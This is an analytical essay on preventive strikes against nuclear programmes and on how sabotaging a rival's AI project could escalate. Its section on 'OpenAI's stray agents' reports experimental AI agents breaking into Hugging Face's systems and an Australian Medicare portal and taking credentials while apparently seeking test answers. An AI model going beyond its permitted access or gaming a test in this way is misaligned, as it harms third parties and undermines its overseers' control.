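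Even a determined programme could be inefficient. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes Iraqi scientists who spent whole days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. Saddam then gave control to his son-in-law, who bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the work began to progress.

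### Would Iraq have had a bomb by 1991?

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Many people credit Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, including Bill Clinton, who said that it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power and was "a really good thing". Testing this claim would require knowing what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, which cannot be established from archives.

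Tamsett makes the most careful case for the raid. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to produce in time. Reiter answers that Tamsett greatly overestimates the reactor's output, and that France would have cut off the fuel once it detected cheating. He adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core, and that these would have delayed a plutonium bomb as well. On his account, Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

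Reiter's argument depends on the inspectors catching Iraq and on France acting on what they found. A critic could also say that successful inspections would eventually have pushed Saddam into a secret programme even without the raid. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the raid probably brought that programme forward.

The Gulf War makes the raid look more successful than it was. Jafar estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. A bomb that fitted on a missile would have taken longer. According to ExportControls.info, the design Iraq was close to finishing in early 1991 was about 120 centimetres across, but Iraq's Al Hussein missile could only carry one 70 to 80 centimetres across. The war stopped all this work, although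 UN inspectors had to find and dismantle what the bombing had missed.

Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, defends the 1981 raid while conceding that it only delayed Iraq's programme. He argues that the delay was just long enough for the Gulf War to end it. This is possible, though nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. A government that bombs a project to gain time is relying on something else to stop the project before that time runs out.

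The claim that the raid stopped an Iraqi bomb is therefore weak, since it depends on the reactor being more productive and inspections less effective than the evidence suggests. There is much better evidence that the raid created a determined secret programme. It is less certain that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because that also depends on how long Saddam would otherwise have left his scientists without clear direction.

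### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 that states authorised to delay another country's acquisition of nuclear bombs. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. The wartime attacks were less successful, because they often missed or because the attackers didn't know where the important sites were.

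Fuhrmann describes some of the cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for Germany's reactors. Bombers then set its production back a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water to Germany. Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant that had survived the Gulf War, considerably reducing one part of Iraq's programme.

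Fuhrmann also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but never carried out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor in 1967, the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa, and the United States considered striking China and North Korea. All five countries that escaped attack built nuclear weapons. Of the countries he lists as attacked before they had a bomb, none is known to have built one since.

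This comparison is weaker evidence for strikes than supporters might claim, because attackers do not choose their targets at random. Iraq and Syria each had one main site when Israel bombed them, so an attacker could expect to succeed. Germany and Iraq also lost wars that ended their programmes. Syria is the most favourable case for a strike, because Al Kibar was a single reactor, built with North Korean help, that Syria could not easily replace. The comparison may mostly show that states attack the programmes already least likely to recover.

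Another study by the same two scholars, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked or seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear programme. They found that governments were more likely to do so when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive in other ways, and found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held them back. In the published version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated an effect of 2.845 (standard error 1.006) for a history of violent conflict between the two states, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers re-ran the analysis in 2020 and got the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but not the judgement about which plans counted as serious. Because the data include plans that governments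 dropped, the results may also be better evidence of which rivals leaders fear than of what leaders finally do.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent. This is their most awkward finding for supporters of strikes, because international law gives an attacker the least justification at that stage. With AI, an early attack would also rest on the weakest intelligence. By the time a rival's systems were visibly designing their own successors, the attacker might have good evidence but little chance of stopping them.

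### What governments knew about Iran in 2025

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had already mastered enrichment. The IAEA estimated that it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% that a bomb needs. If enriched further, it would have been enough for about ten bombs. The dispute was over whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. President Trump said in June that she was wrong. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months, and Israeli officials claimed to have found secret work on weapon components. The IAEA reported "no indication" of a systematic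 weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*. However, its board declared the day before the attack that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement.

Netanyahu's and Gabbard's statements conflict less than they appear to, because Netanyahu was mostly describing how soon Iran could build a bomb and Gabbard was describing whether it had chosen to. Both could be right, unless the Israeli claims about components were also true. Leaders had to decide whether capability or intent mattered more, as they had over Al Kibar.

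### Conflicting reports of the damage

On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Within days, journalists obtained details of a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report that estimated a delay of only a few months. The CIA's director responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. Israel's atomic energy commission estimated a delay of many years, and the Pentagon's estimate in July was one to two years.

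The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought in June that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. In November he told French radio that the strikes had been devastating and had delayed Iran considerably, but that a country with its knowledge could rebuild.

Some estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme measured different things. Restarting a few centrifuges might take months, while rebuilding an underground plant might take years, and the time needed to make a bomb would depend heavily on whether the enriched uranium had survived. Officials also had reason to call their own operation a success. Above all, nobody outside Iran could inspect the sites.

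Before the attack, the IAEA had inspected Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. Afterwards, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and its foreign minister accused Grossi of malign intent for asking to see the bombed sites, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda. Inspectors did visit some undamaged facilities in 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. No inspector has seen the plant, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

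### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. Trump has long said the war was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that American strikes eight months earlier had obliterated the programme. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never began. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

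By mid-November the IAEA could not say where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or what had happened to another 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that this gap in monitoring is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

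Iran also has a new argument against letting inspectors back. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes, since both attacks followed IAEA findings. When the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that the reward might turn inspectors into spies.

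The strikes very probably delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb, since they heavily damaged plants that it would have to repair or replace. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran has since decided to build one. But if it did, the IAEA would now be much less likely to find out than it was in early June 2025.

### Physical delay for an AI project

The Iraqi and Iranian cases show that an attack can destroy equipment, change what the owner wants, drive the work into secrecy, and end outside monitoring. Some of these effects may delay a programme while others accelerate it, and they would not all be equally strong for an AI project.

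Physical damage would probably delay an AI programme for less time than a nuclear one. Iraq never replaced Osirak because France would not rebuild it. An AI company that lost a data centre would still have its staff and copies of its models, and its customers would give it a commercial reason to rebuild, whatever its government thought about superintelligence. Braut-Hegghammer argues in a brief for the Belfer Center that a country that has mastered a technology needs less time to rebuild and has more people in power with an interest in doing so. Both the United States and China fit this description.

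Chips might be an exception. Amazon's damaged data centres in the Gulf were still out of use after six months, even though Amazon was free to buy replacements. China depends heavily on American chips, so it could be in Iraq's position if its suppliers refused to replace the ones it lost. A strike on Chinese data centres might therefore cause a longer delay than an equally destructive strike on American ones.

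### Change of intent

The effect on intent would probably be stronger for AI if the victim had not been trying to build superintelligence. Stokes describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mix of aims, which somewhat resembles Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid. If the cautious agency in the invented case was right, a strike would hit a company training a commercial model. The company's government would learn that a foreign power considered advanced AI important enough to go to war over. That government could then take over the company and start the project the attacker had feared.

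A strike would change less at a laboratory already spending all the money it could raise on superintelligence, as some American developers are. It might even scare away investors and staff. The Belfer Center brief likewise acknowledges that the cost of rebuilding and the fear of another attack discourage some governments.

The United States and China have nuclear arsenals, so neither needs AI to deter air strikes in the way that Saddam wanted a bomb to deter Israel. But if a rival attacked anyway, it would show that those arsenals were not enough. An attack seems most likely to change the victim's intentions if it was a mistake, because the victim was not already pursuing the suspected project.

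### Moving into secrecy

An AI programme would probably move into secrecy faster than Iraq's did. Iraq had to build new sites for its secret programme, whereas a government with a large AI industry could use existing data centres. It could nationalise several companies, move their best researchers into one organisation, and run the work on chips that appeared to be serving ordinary customers. New underground data centres would take years to build, but researchers could stop publishing and companies could stop releasing their best models within days.

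Nationalisation could also leave the country's leading project with more computing power than it had before the attack. Suppose that a country has five equally large AI companies and an enemy destroys all the chips of one. If the government merges the other four, the new project has four times as many chips as any single company had. By the same calculation used to estimate the delay from losing chips, this increase is worth about 15 months of progress.

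The merger might not go smoothly, because the companies may use different chips and software and their staff may dislike working for the state or for former competitors. The Iraqi scientists' endless meetings also show that a government can spend heavily on a secret programme for years and get little for it. But those scientists were trying to master an unfamiliar technology, whereas staff from leading AI companies would already know how to build frontier models.

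The attacker might not notice if the target's programme continued after a strike. After 1981, Iraq used the ruins of Osirak to persuade the world that its nuclear work was over. A burnt-out data centre could just as easily persuade observers that an AI project had ended, especially leaders who had staked their reputations on the strike.

### Loss of monitoring

The loss of formal monitoring would be smaller for AI at present, because no agency inspects AI projects as the IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear sites. Outsiders would still lose much informal evidence. They now learn about AI companies from published models, research papers, staff who talk to journalists, and evaluators such as METR. A nationalised project could cut off all of these, leaving foreign analysts to rely on satellite images and spies.

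If governments later agreed to inspections of AI projects, an attack could damage those inspections as much as the attacks on Iran damaged inspections there. The victim would suspect that inspectors had helped to choose the targets, and other countries would have a reason to keep inspectors out. Even if the victim let them return, it might be unable to clear itself of suspicion. The IAEA knows how much uranium it is looking for in Iran, and could weigh the material if Iran showed it to inspectors. Inspectors at a bombed AI company could count the surviving chips, but they could not show that nobody had kept another copy of the model.

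## How a mistaken attack could escalate

Suppose the cautious agency in the invented case is right, and the suspicious data centre is training an ordinary commercial model. The first government does not want a war, so it chooses covert sabotage. Several more decisions would have to go badly before anyone fired a missile, and either government could stop escalating at each one.

### From a failed training run to missiles

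Suppose an attacker sabotages a company's training run. If the company's engineers blame a bug, they return to a saved copy of the model and carry on. The attacker still believes the project is dangerous and sees it recover within weeks. It may then try something more destructive, which the company is more likely to recognize as an attack.

Sabotage meant as a warning fails if the intelligence behind it was wrong, because an innocent developer, unlike one secretly running an intelligence recursion, would have no idea why a foreign state had attacked it. The developer and its government would look for other motives, such as theft, commercial rivalry, or a rehearsal for disabling the country's networks at the start of a war.

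A state that had been attacked would also have to decide who did it. Few states have both the skill and the motive, so it would be easy to accuse one confidently, whether or not it was responsible. Attackers sometimes plant false clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian intelligence officers. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make false clues easier to plant by imitating another country's coding style and methods.

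The victim might retaliate by disrupting one of the attacker's AI companies, which it would consider proportionate. But the attacker believes it interrupted an AI's recursive self-improvement, so it could take the retaliation as proof of how much the victim valued the project. The attacker cannot easily explain what it feared without admitting the sabotage.

Meanwhile the victim's leaders may conclude that restraint did not protect them, because a foreign power attacked them even though they had broken no agreement and were not trying to dominate anyone. They could respond by taking over the company and hiding its work, which the first government's analysts would read as further evidence of a recursion. Covert sabotage would then be harder, so that government's leader might soon have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it.

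A missile strike would kill people on the victim's territory. The victim could respond by hitting the attacker's data centres, or the bases and ships that launched the missiles. The two countries would then be in a conventional war, which would be more dangerous if they had nuclear weapons. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that a state may be unable to tell whether an intruder in its military networks is spying or preparing to disable its nuclear forces. A hacker searching those networks for a secret AI project could cause the same fear.

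### Accidents that look like sabotage

Escalation could also begin without any attack, because large training runs are often interrupted by ordinary faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Almost all such failures are trivial, but a developer that has heard rivals threaten to spoil training runs has a reason to investigate the serious ones as possible attacks.

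Even a careful investigation could wrongly point to sabotage. Suppose that sabotage causes 1% of serious failures, and that investigators find something suspicious in 90% of those failures and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 serious failures, 108 would look suspicious, but only 9 of those (about 8%) would be sabotage.

In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a fire in a coal bunker. The explosion made it much easier to win public support for the war, although the United States also had other reasons to fight Spain over Cuba.

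Computer intrusions have confused governments in a similar way. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

### OpenAI's stray agents

An AI agent can now do what those teenagers did, without anyone asking it to. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion happened mainly between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible. The start date is uncertain, since Fortune (2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July.

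Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose, and it reported the intrusion to the police. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side from a talk by two of its staff. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement, still unaware of its own part in the attack. By 19 July it was investigating a break-in on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys that the investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI did not realise until it received this reply that the two incidents were the same.

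OpenAI's confession on 21 July left some details unsettled. OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, according to The Record. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign had lasted and, on 30 July, of which outside parties had been involved. The agents had only been looking for the answers to a test, Fortune reports.

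If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, the Chinese government would have known on 16 July that a highly capable AI system had broken in, taken credentials and read internal data. It would also have known that few organisations could build such a system and that many of them were American. If it had asked the US government, American officials would have truthfully denied ordering an attack. OpenAI might well have sincerely denied involvement too.

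A few days later, the United States would have changed its account, saying that a private company had carried out the attack after all, by accident, because its software was trying to do well in a test. Chinese intelligence officers would have had good reason to treat this as a cover story, and some would presumably have been suspicious of the delay.

They might not have heard even that. OpenAI discovered the connection because the victim told it which credentials had been used, and a Chinese state laboratory would be unlikely to share that with an American company. OpenAI was already investigating and might have found the connection in its own records, but probably later.

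In a second incident, which stayed hidden for longer, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of it in September. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, notes that the news broke on the second day of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. If the agent had entered a Chinese government system instead, Xi might have arrived knowing about an American intrusion that his hosts did not know about.

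Neither incident caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and Australia is an American ally. The known harm was also limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, so even a suspicious government might only have protested. Restraint would be harder if a stray agent ruined a rival's most important training run.

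### How states have responded to cyberattacks

Most evidence suggests that people tolerate cyberattacks better than bombings. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their government should respond to attacks that caused similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they thought it did as much damage. Schneider had found similar restraint in war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016.

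A survey of the public cannot show what a president would do, and players in a game know that nobody will die. But Iran's response to Stuxnet also fits the pattern. American officials later blamed Iran for flooding American banks' websites with traffic, and for an attack in August 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran may have been responding to sanctions as well as to the sabotage. No one has publicly linked a missile attack or bombing to Stuxnet.

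Iran has sometimes held back after physical attacks too. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of its most senior generals. Iran warned Iraq before firing missiles at a base there that housed American troops. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries. That night, an Iranian air defence crew expecting American retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. This mistake killed more people than the American strike and Iran's reply combined, even though both governments had tried to limit the exchange.

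After the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran again gave warning before firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, and accepted a ceasefire within about a day. It showed Israel much less restraint, firing hundreds of missiles at it during the same war. When the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, Iran retaliated on a much larger scale and also bombarded the Emirates. One would expect this if Iran's leaders had concluded that a limited response did not protect them, but it does not prove that they had, because many other things had changed by then, including the scale of the attack.

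Iran also had much less ability to hurt the United States than China has. Syria and Iraq, which did not immediately hit back after Israel bombed their reactors, were weaker still. A weak state may hold back because it would lose a larger war, and that reason may not apply to a great power.

### How China has responded

China's reaction to a real American mistake is more informative than the furious Global Times editorial about strikes on data centres, which responded to a think tank. An editorial in a state newspaper is poor evidence of what China's leaders would order.

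In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had used outdated maps. The Chinese government rejected the explanation. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. It did not use force, and it later accepted $28 million for the damage to the building. According to later Chinese accounts, China's leaders also sped up work on weapons for fighting the United States.

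This is fairly reassuring about the first weeks after a mistaken strike, but less so about the following years. The embassy was also far from China, and Chinese leaders would find it harder to hold back if missiles killed engineers in a Chinese city.

China has so far responded to alleged American cyberattacks mostly by publicizing them. After releasing DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, and Chinese state media reported a security company's claim that the attacking internet addresses were in the United States. Those addresses could not show who controlled the computers. The accusation led to no visible retaliation. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. There was no public sign of a military response,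 though China could have responded in secret in either case.

For *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed strategists. They found that Chinese experts doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, and therefore expected both sides to avoid starting one. American experts worried more about stumbling into nuclear use but were more confident of keeping it limited. In a conflict over AI, Chinese leaders might therefore take risks with conventional forces because they believe the fighting would not turn nuclear, while American leaders might think that a small nuclear strike could end it.

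### What RAND's players did

RAND has run crisis exercises in which players have to respond to this kind of uncertainty. After the first year of the series, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and said the aim was preparedness, not prediction. The exercises show what experienced people argue about in a crisis, but they are too few and too varied to show how often such a crisis would end in war.

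*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it.

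Before they knew who was responsible, players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a forceful response to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They considered the two responses mutually exclusive. A government that wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack would be mobilising against the country whose help it needed most, and China would have to work out the reason for the mobilisation.

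Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made players favour more aggressive responses. Waiting looked dangerous, and unlike officers in a nuclear early-warning centre, players had no second sensor to consult.

All the players were on the American side, and only about a third were current or former government officials. Most of the rest were analysts, many from RAND. The organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. A team playing China might have misread the American mobilisation, or recognised the confusion behind it, but nobody tested either possibility.

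The Two Moonshots exercise started with a reported Chinese programme to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, an American company claimed to have reached it already. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage advocated a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them could also remove a chance to notice a false alarm. Players who worried more about the safety of AI itself preferred an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American lead.

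RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises seven games of a third scenario, Societal Warfare, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure, with some of the attacks being physical. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack quickly enough to decide on a response. If the saboteurs had been American instead, players would have had much the same difficulty ruling China out.

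Breakwater, another RAND game, comes closest to addressing preventive attack. It is used to study when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These may help researchers decide what to study next, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely real governments are to attack.

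### Whether sabotage has a ceiling

Advocates of MAIM expect sabotage to stay well below the threshold of war, and Stokes thinks a cyberattack might do so. The record, though limited, supports them. States have sabotaged and hacked one another for decades, sometimes destructively, and have nearly always responded with more hacking, sanctions or accusations.

But in most of those cases neither side thought that losing would end its independence. People willing to sabotage an AI project think that losing the race to superintelligence would end theirs. If they are sincere, they have little reason to stop when quiet methods fail, and the victim may have little reason to accept another attack.

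A mistaken attack might provoke a weaker response at first than a justified one. A government that believed it was weeks from superintelligence could be desperate to protect its project, while one whose citizens were training a commercial model would have lost some money and time. The pressure to escalate would then come mostly from the attacker, who would still believe that the rival's AI was improving itself and would see that the project had survived. The victim's leaders could also feel pressure to escalate once they understood what the attacker feared, because they would then expect further attacks.

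Wildeford and Delaney point out that existential fear can also restrain a country. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, because domination may never come. Nuclear war is also an existential danger, and a much better understood one. This may be the strongest reason to expect a limit to escalation, although it applies more to missile strikes than to a cyberattack that seems cheap and deniable.

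A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much depends on the later steps. Each percentage applies only if the previous step has happened.

| Step after covert sabotage | Ordinary cyber dispute | Both sides fear for their survival |
|---|---|---|
| The victim discovers it | 50% | 50% |
| The victim confidently blames the attacker | 60% | 60% |
| The victim retaliates | 60% | 90% |
| One side turns to missiles | 15% | 50% |
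| Chance of the whole sequence | About 3% | About 14% |

In the earlier threshold calculation, a government that put its loss from a rival's success at 1,000 and ignored the danger of war would attack at a 4% chance of a recursion. If it thinks a war would be as bad as the rival's success and uses the right-hand column, its threshold rises to 31%, just above the 30% chance implied by a single warning.

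Stuxnet's makers did not think Iran's centrifuges were about to end their countries' independence, so they could let the plant recover. A leader who looked only at Stuxnet would use the left-hand column and too readily conclude that covert sabotage is a fairly safe way to act on one warning.

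## Ways to make a mistaken attack less likely

A government that doubts its warning can have someone else check it, ask the rival to explain, or start with a step it can reverse. Each makes a mistaken attack less likely, but nearly all also give a guilty rival more time.

### Deciding beforehand how much evidence is enough

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a written rule, agreed before any crisis, about what evidence each kind of action needs. Satellite images might be enough for a diplomatic protest. Sabotage might need a source inside the project, and a missile strike might also need an independent second source and a written estimate of the chance of error. Such a rule mainly protects against acting on false alarms, especially when frightened leaders would otherwise accept weaker evidence each week.

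Publishing the standard of evidence required for an attack leads to more missed detections, because a rival can keep its project just short of that standard. Keeping the standard secret avoids this but does nothing to reassure an innocent rival. Officials might also treat the standard as an order and feel bound to attack once the evidence meets it. The standard should therefore forbid attacks when the evidence falls short and leave open whether to attack otherwise, though a president could still ignore it.

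Independent review would also help, because analysts are poor judges of their own conclusions. A second team would start from the raw evidence, look for innocent explanations and check whether several reports came from one source. It would need to present its findings directly to the leader, because doubts can get lost in a summary, as the Energy Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes did. Review takes time, and a team whose job is to doubt will sometimes persuade a leader to dismiss a sound warning.

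Having a separate team look for other explanations of the intelligence may not produce agreement. In 2011, President Obama was given estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan, and some of the lowest came from a team that had looked for other explanations. Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. The review showed Obama how uncertain his advisers were, but he still had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

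### Which error to risk

The earlier example of 1,000 secretive data centres, 50 of which house a recursion, shows the drawback of a stricter standard. Suppose each agency independently examines every site, detects 80% of the recursions and wrongly suspects 10% of the other sites.

| Evidence required before an attack | Recursions attacked | Recursions missed | Innocent sites attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
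| A warning from one agency | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| Warnings from two agencies | 32 | 18 | 9 or 10 |
| Warnings from three agencies | 26 | 24 | 1 |

Requiring a second warning before attacking spares about 85 innocent sites but lets 8 more recursions continue. This is worthwhile unless missing a recursion is more than about 11 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. Requiring a third warning spares only 8 or 9 more sites and misses 6 more recursions, so it is worthwhile only if missing a recursion is less than about 1.3 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. A government that considers a mistaken attack the worse error should therefore require a third warning.

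People who agreed on every number in the table could therefore still choose different rows. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence that goes undetected to kill everyone, so he has reason to act on a single warning, although the ban he proposes would at least let inspectors count chips. Mazarr expects a resilient country to survive a rival's success and is more afraid of a needless war, so he would want far more evidence before acting. He would prefer that neither side threatened the other's projects.

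Advocates of MAIM do not have to require the same number of warnings for every attack, because their escalation ladder allows mild sabotage after one warning and missiles only after three. This is sensible if mild sabotage does not lead to escalation. If both sides fear for their survival, it may, and the standard of evidence for mild sabotage should then be closer to the standard for missiles.

### Steps a government can take back

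A government can act on weaker evidence if it can undo the action later. It might suspend a company's chip purchases or freeze its foreign accounts. After the strike on al-Shifa, the American government released the factory owner's frozen money, but it could not restore the factory.

Mild steps are not always reversible. A state that has secretly spoiled an innocent company's training run cannot apologise or pay compensation without admitting the sabotage. An open sanction may do more financial harm but still be easier to put right.

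If the rival is guilty, reversible steps mostly waste time. They also reveal the suspicion, as does asking the rival what a site is for. An AI developer could then copy its model to another site while diplomats talked, whereas Syria could not have moved its reactor when President Bush wanted to expose it publicly. The delay does little harm if the project is years from success but a lot if it is weeks away, and the worried government does not know how close the project is.

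A guilty rival would give the same answer as an innocent one, so the answer would also need checking. This is why so many proposals end up calling for inspections.

### The circle in MAIM's plan for inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis called this circular, because the threat concerns activity that only inspections could reveal. A rival that expects outsiders to mistake its recursive AI development for commercial work has little reason to fear sabotage, and therefore little reason to admit inspectors.

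Abecassis also considers a broader form of leverage, which is to threaten unrelated assets until the rival admits inspectors. This avoids the circularity, because everyone can see whether inspectors have been admitted. In effect, the red line shifts from recursion to refusing inspections. But many innocent companies would also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, and bombing a country's unrelated property to get into its data centres would be worse than most of the mistakes that inspections are supposed to prevent.

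The United States could offer China more chips in return for access to the sites that use them, which would be easier to defend than an attack. It has not tried this in its recent talks with Beijing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides kept export controls out of their September discussion on AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls further. The offer may also be losing its appeal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for the best chip it may buy.

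Chinese officials would be suspicious of such an offer in any case. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they "naturally view" any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Broader leverage could start the process in principle, but neither government has yet shown that it has enough leverage or wants to use it this way.

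### Three inspections or seven

Even a rival that admits inspectors may be unable to prove its innocence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. Inspections would have offered reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

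Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret bomb tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If the country had carried out only one test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better, but a year of clean inspections would still be far from proof that nobody had tested a bomb.

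According to Daley, no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

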